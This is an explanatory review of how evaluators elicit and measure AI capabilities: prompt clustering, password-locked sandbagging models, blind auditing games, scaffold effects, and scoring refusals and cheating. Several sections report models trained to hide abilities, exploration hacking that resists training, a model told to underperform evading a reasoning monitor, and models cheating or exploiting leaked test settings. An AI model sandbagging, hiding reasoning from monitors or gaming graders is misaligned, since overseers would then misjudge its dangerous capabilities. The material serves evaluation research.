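If two models' strengths differ by 1, the stronger model wins about 73 percent of the time. The method starts from random clusters. It then repeatedly calculates each cluster's centre and model strengths from the questions in it, and reassigns each question based on its embedding and which models did better on it. A question can belong partly to several clusters. The method places a new question using its embedding and the result of one comparison between two models on that question.

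Wu and colleagues measured how much using the clusters, instead of one ranking for all questions, improved predictions of which model would win. The table shows the average percentage reduction in prediction loss over three benchmarks. This loss penalises confident mistakes most heavily.

| Known about the new question | Embedding clusters | Corrected clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 6.0 | 7.0 |
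| Text and one model comparison | 8.1 | 26.1 |

The headline advantage of 18 points is the difference in the bottom row. When the method has only the text of a new question, the advantage is about 1 point. So performance data produced better clusters, but the method could rarely match a question to the right cluster from its wording.

The advantage did carry over to another dataset. With 30 clusters built from MMLU-Pro, the corrected clusters reduced the loss on a set of competition mathematics problems by 20.8 percent, compared with 2.5 percent for embedding clusters. This test also used one comparison per new question.

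Clusters based only on embeddings and clusters based only on model performance barely agreed. Their adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.021. In one case, the embedding clusters grouped many chemistry questions together, while the corrected clusters separated questions about interpreting laboratory data from questions about designing something under constraints. Some of the disagreement is probably noise, because by default the method used only seven model comparisons per question.

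Human subject labels did little better than embeddings. The corrected clusters also beat the labels by about 18 points, although the labels were used without the extra comparison. This is a reason to be cautious about assigning prompts by subject, but these labels distinguished fields such as law and physics within sets of fairly similar questions. A label that separates quiz questions from hands-on hacking also captures a difference in format, and format affects which prompt a model needs.

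An evaluator could adapt the method by grouping tasks according to which prompts succeed on them, rather than which models do. To place a new task in a group, the evaluator would have to try at least one or two prompts on it, which is expensive for long hacking exercises. The final score would also need a fresh run to avoid selection bias.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EvalTree*, try to group questions more closely by the skill they require, without using performance data. A language model writes a short description of the skill each question needs, leaving out the question's specific content. The method converts these descriptions into embeddings, clusters them, and divides each cluster again to form a tree. A language model then names each branch by summarising the descriptions below it.

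A model's accuracy can differ widely between the resulting groups, even within one subject. On a mathematics benchmark, GPT-4o mini correctly answered 75.1 percent of the questions about combinations and arrangements, but only 49.1 percent of those that used trigonometry to analyse shapes. Zeng and colleagues also built a tree from one mathematics benchmark and used it to sort questions from another. Models generally did worse on the new questions that fell into their weak groups. The pattern of weaknesses therefore carries over between the two benchmarks, though it could reflect the difficulty of the questions as much as the skills they require.

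Skill descriptions could prevent some routing errors, such as treating a cipher exercise as web security because of its label, provided the model writing the descriptions correctly identifies what the solution involves. A model given only the exercise's opening page may also misclassify it as web security.

Wu and colleagues use their clusters to rank and choose between models, while Zeng and colleagues look for weaknesses to guide training. Neither team tests elicitation or gives different clusters different prompts, so nobody knows whether tasks that need the same skill also benefit from the same prompt.

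### Checks for surface fit

To test whether clustered prompts draw out an ability or fit surface features, an evaluator can change one aspect of the tasks at a time. Each check should measure the gain over a global prompt on the same changed tasks, because these may be easier or harder than the originals.

| Check | Result if the prompts draw out an ability | Result if the prompts fit surface features |
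|---|---|---|
| Random clusters of equal size | The real clusters gain more | The real clusters may also gain more, if wording defines them |
| Prompts swapped between clusters | A prompt keeps its gain where the skill is the same | A prompt keeps its gain where the wording or format is the same |
| Reworded tasks | The gain remains | The gain shrinks or disappears |
| A whole cluster left out of tuning | Some gain remains if the new tasks need similar methods | The gain disappears or becomes a loss |
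| The same skill in a new format | The gain remains | The gain disappears |

The evaluator also repeats the whole search with random clusters, keeping the number and sizes of the groups the same. If random groups do as well as the real ones, the gain comes from having more prompts or more chances to pick a lucky one. Wang and colleagues' clusters passed this check in their ablations, but the check can't detect gains that come from copying answers in similar demonstrations.

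Swapping prompts is more informative when the evaluator chooses pairs of clusters that share either a subject or a layout, but not both. Suppose a prompt for hands-on cipher exercises scores 15 points higher on them than the global prompt. The evaluator then tries it on written questions about breaking ciphers and on hands-on web exercises with the same layout. Gains of 12 points on the cipher questions and 1 on the web exercises would suggest that the prompt helps with ciphers. The reverse would suggest that it mainly helps with the layout, perhaps by explaining where to submit the answer. If every prompt works equally well on every cluster, the suite doesn't need separate prompts. Testing all the swaps for four clusters with ten held-out tasks each takes 120 extra runs, because each task is run once with each of the three other prompts.

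Rewording changes the names, story and layout of a task but keeps the solution the same. It can change which prompt the router picks and how well a prompt works, so the evaluator should run each reworded task twice, once with the prompt the router now picks and once with the prompt used for the original task. If only the original prompt works, the router's choice depends on the wording. If neither works, the prompt probably depends on the old wording, provided the rewriting hasn't made the task unclear.

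Leaving out a cluster comes closest to testing how the method would do on a kind of task that nobody anticipated. The evaluator tunes both the global and clustered prompts without that cluster, then tests both on it. If scores improve on the left-out cluster, that is good evidence that the prompts contain something general. A failure is harder to interpret, because the missing tasks may need a skill that the others don't, as the doors did in the game.

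To test the same skill in a new format, an evaluator could turn a multiple-choice question about a software flaw into an exercise where the model has to find the flaw in real code. They must first update any instruction about answer format, such as a request for one letter. The new version may also require extra skills, such as using a code editor, so the evaluator needs the global prompt's score on it for comparison.

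All these checks need many tasks. If the 10-point gain in the earlier example disappeared on a separate set of changed tasks, an evaluator would need about 230 tasks in each set for the difference between the two gains to be twice its standard error. This assumes that results vary equally in both sets. Reusing the same tasks in reworded form can reduce that number, because each task is then compared with its own reworded version. Most hacking suites have far fewer tasks, so a realistic check could detect only a large loss.

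## Models trained to hide a capability: elicitation checked against a known answer

The checks for surface fit can show whether a gain carries over to changed tasks, but not how close a score is to the model's real ability, which nobody knows for an ordinary model. Some researchers therefore build models whose ability they know in advance. They train a capable model to do badly unless the prompt contains a password, then try to recover the lost performance without the password.

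### How the method works

The score with the password shows what the model can do, and the score without it shows what a simple test would find. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, measure an elicitation method by the share of this gap that it closes:

R = (score with the method − locked score) / (unlocked score − locked score).

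If a model scores 20 percent without the password and 60 percent with it, a prompt that raises the score to 50 percent recovers 75 percent of the gap.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues introduced password-locked models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). They trained models with about 7 billion parameters to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. When they judge whether a model has an ability, they exclude prompts that supply it, such as a translation prompt that includes a French-English dictionary.

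Greenblatt and colleagues mainly tested fine-tuning. On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics problems, training on a single solved example often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples, perhaps because each example trains the model on only a one-letter answer. Greenblatt and colleagues considered their models a poor test of prompting because they had not tried to make them resist clever prompts.

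### Prompting worked on one kind of task and failed on another

Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025) tested prompting directly in *The Elicitation Game*. They used ordinary password-locked models and a kind that is harder to unlock, which they made by adding circuit-breaking. This extra training changes the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) whenever the password is missing, so the lock affects more than the final answer.

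They compared fine-tuning with prompting and activation steering. The prompting methods included demonstrations and prefilling, in which the evaluator writes the first words of the model's reply, such as a phrase that commits it to answering correctly. Activation steering changes the model's internal activations while it runs and leaves the prompt unchanged.

On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability in both kinds of model, but steering failed. On code generation, only fine-tuning recovered it in the circuit-broken models. Hofstätter and colleagues also found signs that combining methods helps, and they recommend fine-tuning wherever possible.

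In a mixed task set, therefore, success on one cluster doesn't show that the prompting methods will work on the others. An evaluator who had checked them only on the multiple-choice questions would have had good reason to trust them, and would then have reported far too low a score on the coding tasks. The cause of the difference is unclear because the two sets differ in subject, difficulty and answer length. One possible reason is that a multiple-choice question needs only one correct letter, while a mistake in any line can make a program fail.

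The study shows a limit on both global and clustered prompts, although it didn't compare them. If no prompt in the pool brings out the ability on coding tasks, choosing a separate prompt from that pool for the coding cluster won't help.

In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) later tried several methods on Mistral models with the same two kinds of lock. "Base" models have been trained only on general text, while "instruct" models have also been trained to follow instructions. The table shows accuracy in percent.

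| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | 57 | 50 | 61 | 25 |
| Five demonstrations | 58 | 51 | 27 | 28 |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 28 | 18 | 58 | 29 |
| Fine-tuning a small add-on | 39 | 21 | 55 | 34 |

The paper doesn't report these models' scores with the password, so we can't calculate how much of the hidden performance each method recovered. On the circuit-broken base model, prefilling scored 61 percent and demonstrations scored 27 percent, so an evaluator who had tried only demonstrations would have missed more than half of what prefilling brought out. On the instruct version, neither method scored much above the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options.

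Fine-tuning did worse than prompting on the password-locked models, despite the advice to prefer it, probably because it used too few examples. Niyigaba and colleagues tested only multiple-choice benchmarks and used four training examples in their main comparison, whereas Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred for such questions. Fine-tuning results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 17 points for one model. A single short fine-tuning run is therefore a weak check on a prompt.

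Methods for editing a model's internal activations have improved since the steering experiments. Tan and colleagues recovered a median of 96 percent of the hidden multiple-choice ability by changing the activations at one layer, and the method worked in 28 of 33 runs on models without circuit-breaking. It failed at every layer of the circuit-broken models. They used runs in which the model answered honestly to calculate the change, and an evaluator of an unknown model would not have those runs.

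### A blind test with one narrow lock

In most of these experiments, the researchers knew which models were hiding an ability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports a blind test at AISI. A red team prepared five models, two of which hid some ability, and a blue team had to find out which two and on which tasks.

Both of these models were versions of Llama 3.3 70B that the red team had trained to imitate the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Cedar underperformed on many kinds of task, and Oak only on hacking exercises. Oak's password was the indentation of the text describing its tools. It scored 13 points higher on the exercises when the lines were indented by two spaces instead of the usual four.

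The number of spaces has nothing to do with hacking skill, so this is an extreme case of a surface feature controlling a score. An average over the whole suite could easily hide the effect.

The blue team first tried demonstrations and sixteen other system prompts (instructions placed before the task). Prompting raised Oak's hacking score by 8 points, but Cedar improved less than some models that were hiding nothing. Those models often improved, even with unrelated text, and different models responded to different prompts. The team also couldn't repeat each combination of prompt, model and task often enough to be confident that a gain wasn't luck.

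Fine-tuning worked much better. After training on one correct solution from the same kind of task, both models did at least as well as they had with the password. The researchers fine-tuned Oak on the hacking exercises only after the game, because the blue team had run out of time. Training on other kinds of tasks barely improved Oak's hacking score, but training on one solved science question raised Cedar's by 17 points.

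Greenblatt and colleagues had seen more transfer, with training on one subject often unlocking hidden ability in others, even when each subject had its own password. But their models, like Cedar, hid ability in all of those subjects. Training on subjects in which the model hid nothing produced only a small gain. An evaluator who uses fine-tuning to check prompts therefore needs solved examples from every cluster.

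The blue team trained the models to stop refusing harmful requests, but this general compliance training did not improve any model's performance. Similar training had worked in earlier studies, including *The Elicitation Game*, though Taylor and colleagues point out that those studies often used training examples much closer to the test tasks.

### When fine-tuning teaches the skill

Oak's hacking score rose by about 36 points after fine-tuning, nearly three times the 13-point gain from the password. By the formula above, the recovery was about 280 percent. Either Oak learned something new from the training example, or the password hadn't brought out its full ability. The score with a password also depends on the prompt, so the "known answer" can be too low.

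Selection bias may have added to the gain, because the team tested the model at several stages of training and kept the one with the largest improvement on the evaluation. In another task, noughts and crosses, the training clearly gave away the answer. The opponent was a program that always made the same moves, so the models could win by copying the moves in the example. Most reached nearly 100 percent, including models that had hidden nothing.

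The problem also arises outside games. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) warns that good training examples may teach a model behaviour it would not have produced on its own. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes formal definitions for distinguishing eliciting a capability from creating one, but the examples still need to be chosen carefully.

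One practical way to test whether training elicits a capability or teaches it is to train on solutions from a weaker model. Greenblatt and colleagues trained password-locked models on answers from Llama 7B, some of them wrong, and the locked models became more accurate than Llama 7B. They can't have copied that extra accuracy from the examples, so at least this part of the gain is likely to be elicitation. However, the models often stayed well below their scores with the password, so training on poor examples can reduce the risk of teaching the capability but lead evaluators to underestimate it.

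How much a fine-tuned score matters depends on what an attacker can do. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) counts fine-tuning as part of elicitation, up to the effort a motivated bad actor would make, but leaves open how much effort that is. If a developer publishes a model's weights (its internal parameters), anyone with enough skill can fine-tune it, so the fine-tuned score belongs in the estimate. If outsiders can only send prompts, a high score after fine-tuning is a reason to search for better prompts, but it doesn't prove that one exists, because fine-tuning may have taught the model the capability.

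### When there are no solved examples

For some dangerous tasks, nobody can supply a good solution to train on. If an evaluator can still judge the results, they can use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces the attempts that score well. This works only if the model sometimes succeeds. Greenblatt and colleagues used it to recover most of the hidden performance in coding, but did worse in mathematics, where the locked model rarely produced a correct solution.

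A model could exploit this weakness by avoiding good attempts. In *Exploration Hacking* (2026), Jang, Falck and colleagues trained models to do this on coding and biology tasks. One model passed about 65 percent of the coding tests normally and 20 percent when its prompt contained a trigger to underperform. When they had trained this behaviour in strongly enough, reinforcement learning failed to remove it. Fine-tuning on correct solutions from a smaller model restored the full score within about 100 training steps.

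These models had learned to resist, so their results don't show that ordinary models will. Jang and colleagues also tested current frontier models and found that some reasoned explicitly about holding back when they knew enough about their training. The frontier models mostly lacked a tendency to act on such plans.

### How far trained-in hiding resembles the real thing

These experiments may not represent other kinds of underperformance, because the researchers trained the models to hide the capabilities they then tried to elicit. Ordinary under-elicitation has causes such as an unclear answer format or a token limit, and the model hasn't been trained to hide anything. A model that strategically underperformed without being trained to might do so for reasons that vary with the task, and might adapt when the evaluator tries a new method.

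Greenblatt and colleagues accept much of this. They note that their models may follow a simple rule about the password, and that real hidden abilities may be harder to bring out because nobody has recently trained the model to use them. They did test whether the lock was easy to remove only because they had added it late. Small models that had the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as many solved examples, though still few. This experiment used a toy task of applying simple functions to digits, so it answers only part of the objection.

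Taylor and colleagues also warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform because of their own goals. But they think underperformance may be easier to detect in a real model, because it might have to reason about when to underperform, and an evaluator could notice that reasoning. Their models had no need to reason about this.

Recovering a capability that a model was trained to hide is therefore only modest evidence that an elicitation method would work elsewhere. A failure is more informative, because the model had the capability and the method missed it. But a failure doesn't show how often the same method would fail on an ordinary model, which hasn't been trained to resist it.

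Locks can also make global methods look better than they are. Cedar's password worked on many kinds of task, so one good intervention could recover performance on all of them. In an ordinary mixed suite, each kind of task may need a different fix. Oak is closer to the ordinary case because its problem affected only one kind of task.

### Using fine-tuning to check prompts on a mixed suite

Fine-tuning is most useful as a check when the evaluator has correct solutions for each cluster and access to the model's weights. It is less suitable for reasoning models if another model wrote the solutions because, as Taylor and colleagues warn, such training may disrupt how a model reasons.

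An evaluator could fine-tune a copy of the model on each cluster's development tasks and compare it with the prompted model on held-out tasks. Suppose the results are as follows, with invented scores in percent:

| Cluster | Global prompt | Cluster's own prompt | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 45 | 60 | 62 |
| Hacking | 20 | 22 | 50 |

On coding, the cluster's own prompt does almost as well as fine-tuning, which suggests that the global prompt was under-eliciting the model. On hacking, both prompts may be poor, or fine-tuning may have taught the model something new. The evaluator could repeat the fine-tuning with solutions from a weaker model and test the retrained model on exercises that depend on different flaws. If most of the gain from fine-tuning remains, the prompts are probably poor.

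Researchers could also use locked models to compare global and clustered prompts directly, which has not yet been done. They could train a model to hide a known amount of ability in each cluster behind a different password, as Greenblatt and colleagues did for separate subjects. They could then optimise both kinds of prompt with the same budget and measure how much ability each recovers in every cluster. For a fair test, they would have to vary the type of lock, because a single password would favour the global prompt and separate passwords would favour the clustered prompts.

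## What evaluators do in practice, and how scaffold choice moves scores

Evaluators usually have days or weeks to test a new model and no known answer to check their result against. They have transcripts of every run, so much of their work is reading the failed ones and deciding whether the model or the set-up caused the failure.

### Sorting failures by their cause

Some experienced testers of AI agents recommend starting with the best scaffold available. The scaffold should at least let the model reason before it acts, use a command line, and continue when a task outgrows its context window (the amount of text it can take in at once). They recommend that evaluators with several scaffolds run them all and keep the best, or explain why some aren't worth running.

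The evaluator then runs the model on the development set and sorts the failures:

- A spurious failure has little to do with the model's ability, and a small fix that works on almost any task removes it.
- A real failure has no obvious fix.
- A trade-off has an easy fix on the task at hand, but the fix may do harm on other tasks.

They repeat this until they have dealt with every major cause of failure, or with the top five if new ones keep appearing. Then they run the test set and handle each type of failure in its own way.

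| Failure | Example | Treatment on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The scaffold cuts off the end of a hacking exercise, including the target's address | Fix it and rerun, repair the run and continue, or count it as a success |
| Real | The model misunderstands how a cipher works | Count it as a failure |
| Trade-off | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Patch it, or count it as a failure if a fix from the development set didn't carry over |

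Suppose a model solves 18 of 40 test exercises, and in four of its failures the scaffold had cut off the target's address. The evaluator repairs the scaffold and reruns those four, and the model solves three, which raises its score from 45 percent to 52.5 percent. Counting all four as successes without rerunning them would have given 55 percent, a reasonable upper estimate if reruns are expensive.

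In the cipher example, the evaluator first tries to help on the development set, for instance by telling the model to test its understanding on a small example before attacking the real target. If the model still misunderstands a cipher on the test set, the evaluator counts the failure as a real limitation, even though explaining that particular cipher might have helped, because the missing facts are specific to one task. Failures caused by missing facts that every task needs, such as the current date or how the tools work, count as spurious, because the evaluator can supply those facts by adding the same text to every prompt.

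Whether a failure counts as spurious or real depends partly on whether a global prompt could fix it. Advice about a common family of ciphers wouldn't help with web exercises, but it could go in a prompt for the cipher cluster. An evaluator who writes a prompt for each cluster might therefore fix some failures that the procedure would otherwise count as real.

Trade-offs are where the choice between global and clustered prompts matters most. Suppose a suite has 20 coding problems and 20 network attacks, and the evaluator considers telling the model to check every step:

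| Prompt | Coding problems solved | Network attacks solved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the checking instruction | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| With the checking instruction | 14 | 3 | 17 |
| Checking instruction for coding only | 14 | 8 | 22 |

An evaluator limited to one prompt would leave the instruction out and miss four coding problems. The evaluator may also patch trade-offs one run at a time under the procedure, which could bring the score closer to 22 without a second prompt. But a patch made after seeing a particular run fail can easily include a hint about that task, whereas an instruction chosen on the development set cannot.

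All this gives the evaluator a lot of discretion, so the procedure includes checks. The evaluator reads every test run that fell short of the best possible score and describes what went wrong, which lets a third party review the sorting. A much higher score on the development set than on the test set suggests overfitting. Frequent failures on easy tasks suggest poor elicitation, and widely varying scores on repeated runs of one task, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10, might too. If the total falls after the evaluator removes or repeats faulty runs, someone may be gaming the test. The evaluator then declares that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically, and ideally another team tries to improve it.

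The testers who proposed the procedure had not yet run it in full, and they describe their advice as informed guesswork. The procedure also depends on reading transcripts to find out why a run failed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers told the model to do worse on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge. Its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. When they also told it to avoid detection, an automated monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of the questions the model had deliberately got wrong. The model was following instructions, so this doesn't show that it would underperform by choice. But someone reading those transcripts would probably have taken most of the deliberate errors for real failures.

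### What published guidance asks for

AISI's elicitation protocol is a checklist that its research teams share. According to AISI's summary, researchers should set a baseline, decide in advance what kind of analysis they will do, and run a pilot. The baseline is the score with an ordinary set-up, which researchers need to tell how much the elicitation added. A pilot on a few tasks can expose a broken tool before the team pays for thousands of runs. The checklist also covers fixing glaring failures and working through the prompt techniques that might help.

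Researchers also have to avoid data leakage, where information about the test tasks reaches the prompt, for example through a solved exercise that is also in the test set. They report failed techniques as well as successful ones, mainly so that colleagues don't repeat the failures. This also helps outsiders judge selection bias, since they should be more sceptical of the best of 40 prompts than the best of two.

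The protocol's other statistical concern is a shift between the tasks used for tuning and those used for the final score. On a mixed suite, a change in the proportions of task types can be enough to make the evaluator choose the worse prompt. With the success rates from the last example, if 80 percent of the development tasks are coding problems, the model averages 59 percent on the development tasks with the checking instruction and 48 percent without it, so the evaluator keeps the instruction. If the test set is split evenly, the model scores 42.5 percent with the instruction but would have scored 45 percent without it. Clustered prompts avoid this problem because the evaluator chooses each one on its own kind of task. They can still perform worse than expected if the tasks within a cluster change, for instance from attacks on old web servers to attacks on new ones.

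*Best Practice*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to explore with two to five items, tune on 70 to 80 percent of the set, and keep 20 to 30 percent for the final score. The Network calls these percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of items matters more.

That caveat matters for small suites. With the earlier suite of 40 hacking exercises of four kinds, an evaluator might explore with four, tune on 28 and keep eight, which leaves two of each kind for the final score. If the model's true success rate is 50 percent, one run on each of the eight exercises gives a standard error of about 18 points overall and about 35 points for each kind. A split designed for large question sets therefore leaves very few exercises for checking a prompt for one cluster. The guidance covers automated question-and-answer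 tests and leaves agentic evaluations to other documents, although the Network considers many of its practices useful there too.

None of this guidance covers whether to use one prompt or several for a mixed suite. The Network allows evaluators to improve prompts by hand or with a language model, and asks them to record every change and its effect. It also advises measuring the components of an ability separately. This supports scoring each kind of task separately, but an evaluator could do that with a global prompt.

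The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, which collects early practices from the industry body's member companies, recommends using several kinds of prompt for the same task to show how much the result depends on wording. One of its examples compares a question about making an explosive device with one about homemade fireworks. A model might refuse one and answer the other, a difference that would reflect its safety training more than its knowledge of chemistry. Running five prompts on every task and averaging the results would obscure the benefit of a prompt that works well on one cluster of tasks.

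The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* gives the strongest reason in this guidance for treating clusters separately. Its testers found that performance can vary greatly between areas of hacking, so a low score in one area isn't enough to judge the others. To imitate an inexperienced attacker, they suggest taking prompts from recorded conversations with inexperienced users. An optimised prompt would be the wrong test of what such an attacker could do.

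The same document describes a tiered system for allocating effort. Evaluators run quick automated tests first, and do bespoke elicitation by hand only if those tests suggest a relevant increase in ability. They reserve full expert testing, which can take several weeks, for large jumps or worrying results. This saves time, but a poor global prompt in the first tier could keep a dangerous cluster from reaching the second. The AI Security Institute lists false negatives of this kind as an open problem. Running a few different prompts in the first tier, and sending a cluster on if any of them scores high, would reduce the risk but produce more false alarms.

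### How developers set up their tests

For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI fitted the tools, time limits and scoring to each test. A few examples show how much they varied:

| Test | What the model had | How OpenAI scored it |
|---|---|---|
| Practical laboratory knowledge | 60 multiple-choice questions | Accuracy, with a second figure that counts refusals as correct |
| Predicting whether altered virus shells will assemble | 5,000 labelled examples, Python and web search | Match with results for 1,100 unseen variants |
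| ExploitBench (attacks on known browser flaws) | Source code, the repair for each flaw, debugging tools | Combined progress over five attempts |
| ExploitGym (attacks on known software flaws) | No internet, a limit on tokens | Only working attacks that use the intended flaw |
| Attacks on a real browser and operating system | OpenAI's Codex scaffold, web access, up to 64 subagents | Whether experts confirmed a working attack |
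| Improving a small language model | One graphics processor, internet access, five hours | Gain over the starting model, or zero for cheating |

A subagent is another copy of a model that takes on part of the work. ExploitBench can combine credit across attempts. If one attempt completes steps 1 to 4 of an attack and another completes steps 3 to 6, the model gets credit for six of 16 steps, although each attempt completed only four.

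This is grouping tasks by hand, into groups narrower than risk domains. Within cybersecurity, one test blocks internet access and another allows it. But many of the differences between set-ups define the task or prevent cheating, and have little to do with drawing out ability. ExploitGym, for example, runs offline partly to stop the model from finding shortcuts. OpenAI reports trying a variety of prompts and scaffolds "where relevant", but doesn't compare one shared prompt with separate prompts for each domain. Its practice therefore shows that a leading developer doesn't rely on a single set-up, but not that separate prompts raise scores.

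In biology, OpenAI also varied the model. Some tests used both the ordinary version and a helpful-only one:

| Test | Ordinary version | Helpful-only version | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the effects of changes to a protein | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Predicting which animal cells coronaviruses can enter | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.75 |

Each version did better on one test, so using only one version for both tests would have lowered one of the scores. The differences are small and may be due to chance, and all four scores are well below the thresholds. Still, evaluators shouldn't assume the helpful-only version is stronger, and should run both when they can.

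The attacks on a real browser and operating system relied little on prompting. OpenAI's experts gave the model a goal and supervised it for safety, but they were not allowed to offer ideas or steer its research. In the browser test, the model produced a working attack after 29 hours, but the build it attacked turned out to lack some of the protections in the public release. The experts then asked it to adapt the attack to the public release, and it succeeded in another 12 hours. Limiting the experts' help suits OpenAI's threshold, which concerns attacks without human intervention. A skilled attacker who steered the model away from dead ends might get more from it, or the same result sooner.

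Anthropic also changes the setting between tests. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes safety tests in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and in settings where the model operates a computer. A test of covert influence campaigns used a helpful-only variant of the model. These choices follow from what each test is meant to measure, but they don't show whether Anthropic tuned a prompt for each risk domain.

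Outside testers have less room to tailor prompts and scaffolds. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 and used five tasks to test the model's possible effect on the pace of AI research (METR, 2026). One was a constrained contest to train a small language model quickly, and another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments. Five tasks can't easily be divided into a development set and a held-out set, let alone clusters. A prompt tuned to the training contest would be tuned to a single task, with the risks already described.

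### One model, two scaffolds

The clearest recent example of a scaffold's effect comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive environments, all of which humans can solve. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), published by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reports two scores for the model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's Standard harness, which treats all providers' models alike, and 99.9 percent with a harness that uses context-management features designed by OpenAI.

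Context management determines what a model can still see when the record of its actions grows too long. If a model learns early in a game that a blue switch opens a door, and the scaffold later deletes that part of the record, the model has to rediscover the rule and may run out of moves. A scaffold that keeps a good summary preserves the rule. The developer knows how its model was trained to use such summaries, so the developer's own context management features may suit the model better than a neutral design.

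The 37-point gap is far larger than any gain from prompt optimisers on the chess puzzles. The benchmarks are too different for an exact comparison, but on long interactive tasks an evaluator would be wise to look for a better scaffold before refining the prompt's wording. If ARC-AGI-3 had a danger threshold of 80 percent, the choice of harness would have determined whether the model reached it.

ARC-AGI-3 isn't a dangerous-capability test, and each harness was used for the whole benchmark. The result therefore shows how much capability a poor match between model and scaffold can hide, but not whether different groups of tasks need different scaffolds.

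A larger budget can have a similar effect. In Epoch AI's runs on FrontierMath Erdős, a set of mathematics problems, AI solved two problems under a fixed budget and reportedly five across all attempts. The higher number counts problems solved at least once, and because limits varied between attempts, it isn't the success rate of any particular set-up. FrontierMath Erdős also doesn't test a dangerous capability.

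### Refusals, cheating and leaked answers

Evaluators have to decide how to count runs that are not genuine successes or failures, such as refusals. GPT-6 Astra answered 63.3 percent of questions on practical laboratory knowledge correctly, below OpenAI's threshold of 80 percent. When OpenAI counted refusals and evasive answers as correct, the score was 90 percent.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested the model, instead leaves refused questions out of its scores. Doing the same here would give about 86 percent, since nearly 27 percent of the answers were refusals. This assumes the refused questions were no harder than the rest. Either adjustment puts the model above the threshold.

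OpenAI calls the adjusted score, which counts every refusal as correct, a conservative upper bound, but describes its evaluations in general as a lower bound on what the model could do. Both can be true because the adjusted score is the highest that removing refusals could produce with the same prompt and scaffold. A better set-up could still turn wrong answers into right ones.

Cheating is a bigger problem than refusals because it can make a higher score meaningless. METR summarises a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks the model completes half the time. METR's June 2026 estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol were 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored runs in which the model cheated.

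The same set of runs can give different success rates depending on how the evaluator scores cheating. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 40. Its success rate is 40 percent if cheating counts as failure, 50 percent if the evaluator excludes those runs, and 60 percent if cheating counts as success. The differences can be larger when the result is a time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds 50 percent of the time. If the model's success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, a small increase in that rate makes the time horizon much longer.

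The model was the same in all three estimates, so the higher figures don't represent more ability. METR doesn't consider the figures robust, and it had already warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the two larger ones shouldn't be taken literally. The lowest could still be too low, because a model that cheated on a task might have solved it honestly if the shortcut had been closed. The best remedy is to close the shortcut and rerun the task, just as evaluators would fix a broken tool and rerun.

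A prompt optimiser can exploit a grader's rules, and it can also make cheating worse. If each cluster of tasks has its own prompt, each search could find a different shortcut, so the evaluator has to read successful transcripts from every cluster.

A scaffold can also accidentally leak an answer. In one of OpenAI's protein tests, the model had to find which of five candidates would bind to a target, and it was not supposed to know that exactly one would. Some earlier versions of the model worked this out from a setting in the test environment whose name contained "single_true". The leak was one reason OpenAI retired the test.

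Sometimes it is less clear whether an unexpected route should count. On one ExploitBench task, GPT-6 Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published flaw, and used that to take control of the program. A real attacker might not care which flaw the attack used, but success through a remembered flaw is weak evidence that the model could attack software whose flaws nobody has published. OpenAI therefore added a set of flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended, and GPT-6 Astra did much better on them than GPT-5.6 Sol. Its higher scores on those tasks can't come from remembering the published flaws.

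### Comparing models or finding the highest score

Evaluators want to compare models fairly, which favours using one scaffold for all of them. They also want to know how dangerous each model could be, which favours tailoring the scaffold to the model and the task. The Network resolves part of this conflict by separating how a model produces its answers from how the evaluator grades them. Grading should always be the same, but prompts and settings can differ if the purpose is to find out what each model can do.

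A common scaffold isn't necessarily neutral. Consider two models on the same hacking exercises:

| Model | Common scaffold | Scaffold tuned for that model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 percent | 55 percent |
| B | 40 percent | 70 percent |

The common scaffold makes A look more dangerous than B, perhaps only because A's developer trained it on similar software. If the threshold is 60 percent, the evaluator would also wrongly clear B. The results with the common scaffold would still correctly measure how the two models do, but only when a user plugs them into that software.

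But tailored scores can also mislead if one model got three weeks of tuning and the other got two days. The AI Security Institute treats it as an open question how much effort should go into bespoke elicitation for each model and how that affects comparisons. One solution is to hold the effort constant and let the result vary, by giving each model the same number of candidate prompts, tokens and hours of expert attention on the same development tasks. The comparison is then between what an equal search finds in each model. This still isn't perfectly fair, because testers who know one company's models well will get more out of those models in the same hours.

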